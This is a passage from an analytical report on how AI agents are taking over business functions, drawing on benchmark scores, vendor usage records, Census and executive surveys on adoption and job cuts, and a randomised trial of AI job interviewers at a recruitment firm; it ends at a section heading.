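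*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete with 80 percent success, and finds about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam converts scores from a different index into METR horizons, which adds error, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, but the gap would still be large if the estimates were off by several times. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

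An agent's benchmark score also differs from the share of staff time it saves because people have to check its work. Suppose a design team's projects each take 10 hours, and 40 percent of them are as self-contained as those on the Remote Labor Index. The team gives these to an agent, and a designer spends an hour checking each result and redoes the project from scratch if the work is bad. The share of staff hours saved is then 0.4 × (score − 0.1), so the team loses time if the agent scores below 10 percent.

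| Score on self-contained projects | Staff hours saved |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | none |
| 8.3% | none |
| 15.8% | 2.3% |
| 41.3% | 12.5% |
| 82.6% | 29% |

In this example, more than tripling the score from 2.5 to 8.3 percent saves no staff hours. When the score rises 2.6-fold, from 15.8 to 41.3 percent, the savings grow more than fivefold. Doubling the score to 82.6 percent raises the savings only 2.3-fold, and even a perfect agent would save no more than 36 percent of hours, because it doesn't work on the other 60 percent of projects. If the team works for a client who would sue over a mistake, the checks might take three hours instead of one. A score of 41.3 percent would then save only 4.5 percent of staff hours.

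The agent's running costs would reduce the savings further. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But agents can become cheaper or faster even when their scores improve only a little. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 percent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40.

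A benchmark also stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it. Researchers must then write harder tasks, as METR did this year, and scores on the new test are hard to compare with the old ones. If scores on the Remote Labor Index keep following the logistic curve fitted above, the best agent will reach 90 percent in about ten months, around September 2027. The design team in the example would still be doing about two thirds of its work by hand at that point.

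## What usage records show about work delegated to agents

Companies don't necessarily give real work to agents that do well on tests. AI companies have direct evidence of what people hand over, because every request to their chatbots and agents passes through their servers. They can count delegated work within days, long before it affects a payroll. But they choose how to categorize the work, they sell the product, and they know almost nothing about their customers' staff.

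### How a conversation becomes an economic statistic

Much of the public evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), uses a random sample of a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million records from its programming interface, or API, all from one week of November 2025. Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software, which can then send requests without anyone typing them.

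To protect privacy, Anthropic has Claude, rather than its researchers, read and classify the conversations. Claude matches each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The most common task in November was "modifying software to correct errors", which accounted for 6 percent of chats and about 10 percent of API records. Claude also labels how the person and the AI divided the work. In a directive conversation, the person sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the person sends comments as needed. Anthropic counts both as automation. Augmentation, or complementary use, covers conversations in which people learn, check their own work or improve something with Claude.

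These labels do not measure how much the AI decides. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automating use, although Claude has few choices to make. Building a website with Claude over twenty rounds of suggestions may count as complementary use, even if Claude wrote every line of code.

Anthropic also leaves out small groups so that nobody can identify a customer. In its country data, a cluster of similar requests needs at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts to be included. Its research on API agents sets a minimum number of customers. A workflow that three banks run at very high volume could therefore be missing from the published data.

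### Automating use in chat and through the API

The automating share of chat rose in 2025 and then fell part of the way back:

| Sample | Automating use in chat | of which directive | Complementary use in chat | Automating use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% | not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | about 49% | 39% | about 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% | about 75% |

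The share of chats classed as automation grew by about 14 percentage points a year when measured from January to August, but by about 5 when measured from January to November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively in the autumn. Anthropic also used a newer model to label the November conversations, which may have changed the results slightly.

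In February 2026 the API figures became harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that the automating share of API use had fallen sharply while the complementary share had risen slightly, so many more records must have fitted neither category. During those months, coding was moving from chat to the API through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests, each with its own task label. The measured automating share may therefore have fallen because agents were doing more of the work.

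The newest edition, which Anthropic published in June 2026, samples conversations continuously instead of for one week and labels what each conversation produces. It also rates how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points more than conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same task in Claude Code. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, whereas in Claude Code the person typically writes one prompt. The gap persists when the products run the same model, so a company could delegate more work by changing the product its employees use.

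### Task coverage and its rate of change

The index also tracks the share of jobs in which people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. That share rose from 36 percent in early 2025 to 49 percent by November, and had barely changed by February 2026. The later figures combine all the samples so far, and a larger pool is more likely to include rare tasks, so some of the increase may come from the method.

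Coverage of this kind also cannot fall, because a task stays on the list once it has appeared. The flat reading in February means people brought Claude few new kinds of work, but they could still have been delegating far more of the old kinds.

*Economic primitives* estimates *effective AI coverage*, the share of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully, by weighting each task by the time it takes and by Claude's success rate. Data entry workers score near the top although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but they score lower than that share suggests because it doesn't cover their laboratory work.

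Even a simple estimate of speed can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would even out across US states within two to five years, based on the change over three months. Two months later, with another quarter of data, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

### Observed exposure

Exposure indices usually rate what AI could do. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* introduced *observed exposure*, which combines such a rating with usage records. The rating comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise.

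A task counts towards observed exposure if it scores above zero and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks of each occupation according to the time workers spend on them. Suppose a support representative spends half the day answering billing queries, which businesses have automated through the API, 30 percent writing letters with Claude's help, and 20 percent on phone calls that never appear in the records. The occupation's observed exposure is

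0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 65 percent

Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. The gap between possible and actual use may be smaller than those figures suggest, because observed exposure counts complementary use at half weight. People might be using Claude for as much as 66 percent of the work in these occupations, measured by time. However, the gap may also be larger, because the theoretical ratings reflect models from early 2023, before most of today's agents existed.

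Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no observed exposure. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers still do it themselves, so the 75 percent does not mean that Claude does three quarters of all programming.

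Anthropic checked the measure against official job forecasts. For every additional 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen measurably compared with workers who had no exposure, although the method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more.

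Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft also rated how applicable generative AI is to different occupations, in *Working with AI*. In the survey for the June edition of the index, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do alone. Their estimates were consistently higher than their occupations' observed exposure, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

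### Who decides what in a coding session

Records of agent use are more useful here than chat records, which include a great deal that is not delegation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, Claude listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude.

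The kind of work changed considerably in seven months:

| Kind of session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose 27 percent. The price estimates are rough, but together with the change in the mix of work, they suggest that people were delegating more of the work that surrounds programming.

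People from other professions did nearly as well with Claude Code as software staff. Their sessions reached *verified success* 26 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for people in software jobs. Verified success means that Claude judged the goal met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Knowing the subject mattered more than profession. Novices in the subject reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant can therefore use an agent to write a script that the firm would once have requested from its software team. This reduces the demand for programmers, but in the records it looks like an accountant trying a new tool.

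The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person is always present. Anthropic notes that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. A company whose agents repair failing software overnight, unattended, would not appear in the data, although it has probably gone further in replacing human work than the companies that do.

### How long agents run alone

Another measure is how long an agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. The longest 0.1 percent of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

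Individual users probably delegated more over time even though the median held steady, because Claude Code was quickly gaining inexperienced customers. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9 percent of its stretches of work compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests they were still watching.

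Running time is a poor measure of how much work an agent does, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and one that gets stuck may run for longer. METR's time horizons instead measure how long a job would take a person. Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle, so greater trust could speed up delegation even if the models did not improve.

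### OpenAI's and Perplexity's records

OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its own agent for coding and office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared Codex with ChatGPT by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Its use differed greatly between groups:

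| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business customers | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the share of business users on Codex was just above zero in August 2025, so it rose by about 17 percentage points in ten months. This is one of the few growth rates we can calculate from vendors' figures, but it measures adoption by users, not the share of their work that agents do. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the tenth of firms that use its AI most are pulling further ahead of typical firms. People write *skills*, which are reusable instructions for an agent, when they expect to hand over the same work again. According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, 19 percent of weekly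 users at the heavy-using firms use skills, compared with 3 percent at typical firms.

OpenAI also had a model estimate how long the delegated tasks would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6 percent of individual Codex users in May 2026 had made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work. Johnston and colleagues found that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Part of the increase may come from people making more requests, rather than larger ones. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who makes 5 requests has about a 5 percent chance of including one, and someone who makes 30 has about a 26 percent chance.

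Johnston and colleagues also describe two studies of Perplexity, an AI search company. The first found that people used its browser agent for many purposes, including work, shopping, travel and learning. The second compared a search product with a more autonomous one on matched tasks. The more autonomous product did more of the work and took less time, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it.

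### What the records leave out

A vendor's usage records cover only its own customers. If a firm moves its support agent from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI records less usage and Anthropic records more, although the firm has delegated nothing new. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, covers more vendors but only the customers who use it.

Usage records also leave out staffing, which is a more serious omission. At OpenAI, AI output per user in customer support grew 32-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, more than in engineering. That figure doesn't show whether the support team shrank, grew or stopped hiring. *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (Virtualization Review, 2026) points out that tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value. An agent that writes a long report and then throws it away generates more tokens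 than one that gives a short, correct answer. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Employees clearly would not have done most of that work themselves.

Agents also do work that nobody did before. One of the fastest-growing uses of the API in early 2026 was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. A sales team that wrote 50 personal emails a day may now send 5,000. Multiplying the extra emails by the time each would take a person gives a large number of hours, but the firm would never have paid people to work those hours.

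The vendors' interest in the results is harder to correct for. They benefit when their agents appear capable and widely used, and also when the public believes that people remain in charge. In Anthropic's reports, Claude judges whether Claude succeeded. Two of the academics on OpenAI's paper worked as paid contractors for the company. Anthropic publishes part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the work, but they usually can't choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies and Anthropic ran the data collection.

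### The measure closest to a whole function

The most useful log measure for business functions is automated API traffic sorted by workflow. When a company builds an agent into its software, the agent sends requests regularly as part of normal operations, often without an employee starting them. These workflows also resemble business functions more closely than O*NET's tasks do. Anthropic's API data include automated support for billing problems, invoice processing and the sorting of incoming email. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the shares of traffic from sales outreach and from automated trading both at least doubled.

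Chat and Claude Code sessions are weaker evidence about whole functions, because they usually mean that an employee is still doing the job with help. Observed exposure includes API use and gives automated work full weight, which is why customer service representatives rank so high. But it combines the evidence by occupation and measures whether people use Claude for a task at all, so it hardly changes when a company's agent goes from handling a tenth of its cases to all of them.

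API traffic has weaknesses too. Anthropic reports shares of traffic, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the API. If billing support starts at 4 percent of traffic and its requests grow by half while coding agents cause total traffic to double, its share falls to 3 percent even though agents are handling more cases. Anthropic also cannot link separate requests into one case or tell whether an employee checks the results afterwards. In its study of agents, about 73 percent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way.

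The speed of a handover depends on the function's total work as well as the amount agents do. In November, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) made a rough comparison of the two for researchers, using about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, but only 27.6 percent of researchers' working time. Data analysis is therefore probably passing to Claude sooner than other parts of research, though the figures do not measure how much of it scientists still do themselves.

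A vendor's records show how many support cases its agent handled, but only the company using the agent has the total number of cases. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 6,000 billing queries a month. If the insurer's staff used to answer 10,000 and now answer 4,000, the agent has taken over 60 percent of the work. The vendor's records would be the same if staff answered 5,000 before and still do, because customers ask more questions when replies are instant. In that case, the agent has not replaced anyone.

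## What firms report in surveys

AI vendors lack information about firms' staffing, and surveys are the quickest way to collect it from thousands of firms. So far, firms report that AI use is spreading steadily and has led to very few job cuts, although many managers expect cuts soon.

### The Census Bureau's two-week survey

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year, covering nearly all kinds of employer outside farming and government. It divides them into six panels and contacts one every two weeks, so each business gets the voluntary questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year.

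Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the series, shows that 17.3 percent of employers had used AI in the two weeks to 16 November 2025, and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. A logistic curve through those points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a growth rate (k) of about 0.5 a year and takes just under nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That is close to the pace Gupta and Kumar assume for New York, and about a sixth of the pace at which agents' scores rose on the Remote Labor Index.

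Use varies with the size of the firm. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six rounds up to early October:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure had been around 30 percent in February, which implies a k of about 0.7. The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen employees.

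Small changes from one round to the next mean little because consecutive rounds go to different businesses. For example, reported use fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two rounds in early 2026, but the businesses in the second round had reported 17.3 percent twelve weeks earlier.

A larger worry is that most businesses do not reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent for the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau corrects for differences in response by state, industry and size, but it cannot correct for AI users being any more willing to answer a survey that asks about AI. If they were twice as likely to reply as other businesses, a reported 24.6 percent would mean a true share of about 14 percent.

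The estimate of speed holds up better than the level. If AI users are r times as likely to reply as other businesses, then

reported a/(1 − a) = r × true a/(1 − a)

Taking logarithms turns r into an added constant, ln r, which cancels when we subtract the value at one date from the value at another to find k. The growth rate is therefore right even if the level is wrong, as long as r stays the same and the ceiling is 100 percent.

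### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used an AI agent only on its support desk could truthfully answer no. From 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked about use "in any of its business functions", which is much closer to what this report covers.

Figures from before and after the wording change are not comparable. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that reported use grew from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent under the new wording. That jump was larger than the growth of the previous two years. Combining the two series would suggest a sudden rush to adopt AI that did not happen. The Bureau also collected no data for six weeks before the change because of the federal shutdown, so the two wordings never overlap.

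A second change followed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which the White House issued in September 2026. To comply, the Bureau has asked businesses since 19 October whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that the term replaces AI. One of its examples is "virtual SI agents for customer service".

The new term, "super intelligence," seems to have made little difference to reported use. In the first two rounds with the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 percent of firms reported use, up from 21.8 and 22.4 percent in the same panels twelve weeks earlier. Those rises of about two and a half points were slightly faster than the average for the year. It would take more rounds to rule out a small effect, since respondents who think of super intelligence as something from the future might now answer no.

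### How many firms say AI cut jobs

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions, known as a supplement, and put it to all six panels. The first ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and the second from November 2025 to February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses replied. Both asked how AI had affected the business's total employment in the last six months:

| Answer | First supplement | Second supplement |
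|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are almost certainly percentages of firms that use AI. In their paper on the first supplement, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, reported that about 5 percent of *firms using AI* had seen employment change because of it, which matches the sum of 2.8 and 2.6. Newspapers and even the abstract of the later paper shorten this to "2 percent of firms". With 18 percent of firms using AI, the share of all firms reporting a decrease is about

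0.18 × 0.020 = 0.36 percent

or one firm in 280.

The choice of base can reverse the trend. Among AI users, the share reporting a decrease fell from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. Among all firms, it rose from about 0.13 to 0.36 percent, because AI users had grown from about 5 to 18 percent of firms. Part of that growth comes from the wider wording, so the true rise is smaller.

The supplement also covered individual tasks. Tabarrok reports that 44 percent of AI users said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 11 percent said it introduced a task that nobody had been doing, and 10 percent said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Within that last group, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 percent in the first supplement to 7.1 percent in the second. As a share of all firms, the second figure is

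0.18 × 0.10 × 0.071 ≈ 0.13 percent

or about one firm in 780. Ignoring the survey weights, that is some 150 of the 117,000 businesses that replied.

The group is growing quickly from almost nothing, but it is hard to say how quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) records that the question changed between the two supplements, and the Bureau never defined "a large number". In the first supplement, 27 percent of AI users said that AI had replaced some worker tasks. If the comparable figure in the second is 10 percent, replacement became much less common among users but more extensive in the firms that did it. That could have happened, since many newcomers only use a chatbot for emails.

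Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks. This figure cannot have the same base as Tabarrok's 44 percent, because firms that only augment tasks are a subset of all firms that augment them. The 66 percent probably excludes the many AI users who reported no effect on tasks.

The second supplement was the first to include a question on which business functions use AI. Among firms using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT, while distribution, production and sourcing came last. More than half used it in three functions or fewer. Tabarrok adds that 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Only 15 percent had built new workflows, and the reorganization models imply that agents are most likely to take over whole functions at these firms.

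In a regression in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report job decreases, as were firms that invested more in their operations to use it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with decreases after controlling for those two factors. Rebuilding one support desk around an agent may therefore affect staffing more than giving a thousand employees chatbots. The regression does not prove cause and effect, since a firm that already plans to shrink may bring AI into many functions for that reason.

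### What executives say and expect

Other surveys ask senior managers to look further ahead. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, partly because executives are more willing to answer a central bank.

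Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI. More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. These forecasts are roughly consistent, since firms need about 0.6 percent fewer workers if each worker produces 1.4 percent more and output grows by only 0.8 percent.

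A cut of 0.7 percent would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. But a firm of 1,000 people would lose seven jobs in three years, which most employers could manage by not replacing people who leave. Executives at large firms expected bigger cuts than the average. Employees in the United States, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

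The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78 percent of US firms in this survey used AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for the same months was 18 percent. Weighting firms by number of employees closes part of the gap, raising the Census figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. The Census question also covers only two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues note that published adoption rates differ by more than a factor of ten, and attribute this to differences in samples, question design and respondents' incentives. Comparing a figure from one survey with a later figure from another therefore does not give a usable measure of how fast adoption is growing.

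McKinsey surveys managers every year and asks specifically about agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The rise at large organisations implies a k of about 0.6, similar to the Census figure for large firms. However, respondents judged for themselves whether they were "scaling" agents, and the word may refer to a single team.

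In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year, but in the 2026 survey only 14 percent reported that it had. Now 39 percent expect a reduction in the year ahead. If managers overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17 percent will report a reduction in 2027.

In McKinsey's survey, 14 percent of respondents report cuts, compared with 2 percent of AI users in the Census supplement. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* says that McKinsey's figure also covers only organisations using AI, so the base does not explain the gap. Timing may contribute, since McKinsey asks about a whole year instead of six months and did its fieldwork several months later, in May and June. Firm size may also matter. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36 percent of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue,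 according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The Census answers on employment hardly vary with firm size, but the Bureau's top size class starts at 250 employees and includes many firms far smaller than those with $1 billion in revenue.

S&P Global, a financial data company, reports the share of businesses that added staff because of AI minus the share that cut staff because of it. This net figure was −5 points for the past year, after a neutral or slightly positive result in its previous report, and businesses forecast −2 points for 2026. A net figure of −5 could mean that 5 percent of firms cut staff and none added any, or that 20 percent cut and 15 percent added. The second case would mean far more upheaval for workers.

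The evidence is thinner for the European Union as a whole. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, published by The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to produce its articles, summarises an October 2026 European Commission briefing. According to the summary, roughly three in ten workers use AI tools and about three in ten enterprises have adopted AI, with no clear link so far to unemployment, earnings or hours.

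### Why forecasts of adoption come true and forecasts of cuts do not

Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expected use in the Census survey with reported use six months later. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecast was almost exact. Employment forecasts look very different:

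| What respondents forecast | Forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use within six months, all US firms (late 2025) | just over 20% | just over 21% |
| AI-related fall in headcount within a year, McKinsey (2025) | 32% | 14% |
| AI-related change in employment, US firms using AI (early 2024) | about 12% | 4.3% two years later |

The last row combines the two Census supplements, so it compares different sets of AI users, but the expected changes had not happened even after two extra years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the same pattern within individual functions. Expected reductions exceeded observed ones in nearly all of them, and managers expected the largest reductions in service operations, supply chain and software engineering.

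A manager can start using AI by buying a subscription, but cutting staff depends on the agent finishing whole cases, the firm changing its procedures, and demand not growing, so cuts can take longer than planned. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan, whom IDM quotes, thinks the limit is increasingly the organisation's ability to absorb change. If so, many of the expected cuts may still happen, but later than expected. Telephone companies needed two or three years to prepare a single exchange for dial service. Forecasts of cuts are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs will go next year, though they may still be right about which functions will lose jobs first.

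### What one answer per firm leaves out

Even reports about the past depend on what the respondent knows. EIG (2026), a US policy research group, points out that AI may be built into specialised software without the user's knowledge, and that a vague or very technical definition of AI can raise or lower reported use. A bakery owner knows whether the bakery uses AI, but someone in the finance department of a large insurer may not know which AI tools the claims team started using last month.

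In the second supplement, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms said they used it in a business function. By this rough check, workers in at least 5 percent of firms used AI without the firm reporting its use in a business function.

Counting firms also gives small and large employers equal weight. In a group of 99 firms with 10 employees each and one with 10,000, the large firm could hand its support desk to agents and cut 1,000 jobs. Only 1 percent of firms would have reduced employment, but 9 percent of all jobs would be gone. Weighting by employment helps, and Tabarrok says it gives essentially the same result for the Census data. But the Bureau asks only whether employment rose or fell, so cutting 4,000 support positions at Salesforce and cutting one receptionist at a dental practice would each count as a "decrease".

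Hires that never happen are even harder to detect in surveys. Intercom avoided hiring about a hundred support staff. A manager there could reasonably answer that AI had not changed total employment, since nobody left. Another manager in the same position might answer "decreased", counting the people the company would otherwise have hired. If AI's first effect is slower hiring, as Irwin and Brown suggested, the 95.7 percent of firms that reported no change include an unknown number where AI has already begun to replace workers.

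The Census Bureau proposed in September to move the question about total employment into its regular survey and to add a new one about AI's effect on new employees, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). That would turn two snapshots taken two years apart into a regular series, and separate hiring from headcount for the first time. Only businesses that say they use AI would see these questions, so a call-centre company that loses its biggest client to an AI agent, but uses no AI itself, would not be able to report the jobs it lost.

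## Single functions studied from the inside

A few researchers and companies have tracked a single function as it adopted AI agents, counting the cases, staff and hours. This is the most direct evidence available, whereas a survey answer depends on what one manager knows about the firm. But it comes from a handful of organisations that chose to take part.

### A randomised trial of AI job interviewers

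*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a trial in which PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that is part of the outsourcing group Teleperformance, had an AI voice agent conduct its job interviews. In the Philippines, PSG hires customer service representatives for large American and European firms.

Recruitment at PSG has eight steps. The company creates a profile of each applicant, screens it, schedules an interview and holds it. The applicant then takes a language and reasoning test, a recruiter reviews everything and decides, and a background check and onboarding follow. The agent took over the interview, which lasts 10 to 20 minutes. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, worked through the recruiters' question guide and asked follow-up questions. A recruiter still reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and made the decision.

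Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. It sent 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to recruiters, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two. Of these, 78 percent picked the AI.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to recruiters. They were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. Almost half of PSG's recruiters had predicted lower retention, and only 13 percent had predicted higher. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

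The agent covered more of the required topics than the recruiters did. Recruiters gave higher scores to interviews they had not conducted, so some of the extra offers may have come from lenient reviewing. Lenient reviewing should have led to weaker hires, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the agent were 6 percent more likely to start work and to last a month.

Hiring did not get faster. For remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median times were:

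| Stage | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.51 days | 0.32 days |
| Interview to decision | 2.58 days | 6.69 days |
| Decision to first day at work | 12 days | 12 days |
| Whole process | 19 days | 22 days |

The agent could call at any hour, but the recruiters then took longer to decide on people they had never spoken to. The difference in how long the whole process took is only borderline significant, but speeding up one step clearly did not speed up the function, because the queue moved to the next human step.

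The savings also depend heavily on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a recruiter's interview costs $2.48 at low wages, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. With a one-time setup cost of $10,000, the cheapest AI pays for itself after 8,475 interviews, and the most expensive never does. At high wages, where a recruiter's interview costs $6.37, the cheapest AI breaks even after 1,972 interviews. These figures exclude any extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct.

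The trial can't show how many recruiters PSG would need with the agent, because the same 131 recruiters reviewed applicants from every group. As a rough upper limit, the agent would have saved recruiters about 10,000 hours, or the work of 19 full-time people over three months, if all 40,103 applicants assigned to it had completed a 15-minute interview. To measure staffing directly, PSG could give the agent to half of its 26 application sites, chosen at random, and compare the number of recruiters between the two halves a year later.

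Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limited their ability to pick favourable results afterwards. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls the trial's evidence on outcomes unusually direct.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a process that leaves people less to do, in which applicants submit their answers on an online platform without talking to an interviewer and AI assesses them. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, Jabarian's trial is the first in a series meant to cover the whole chain of work in recruitment outsourcing. For now, the randomised evidence covers steps within recruitment, not the whole function.

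### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

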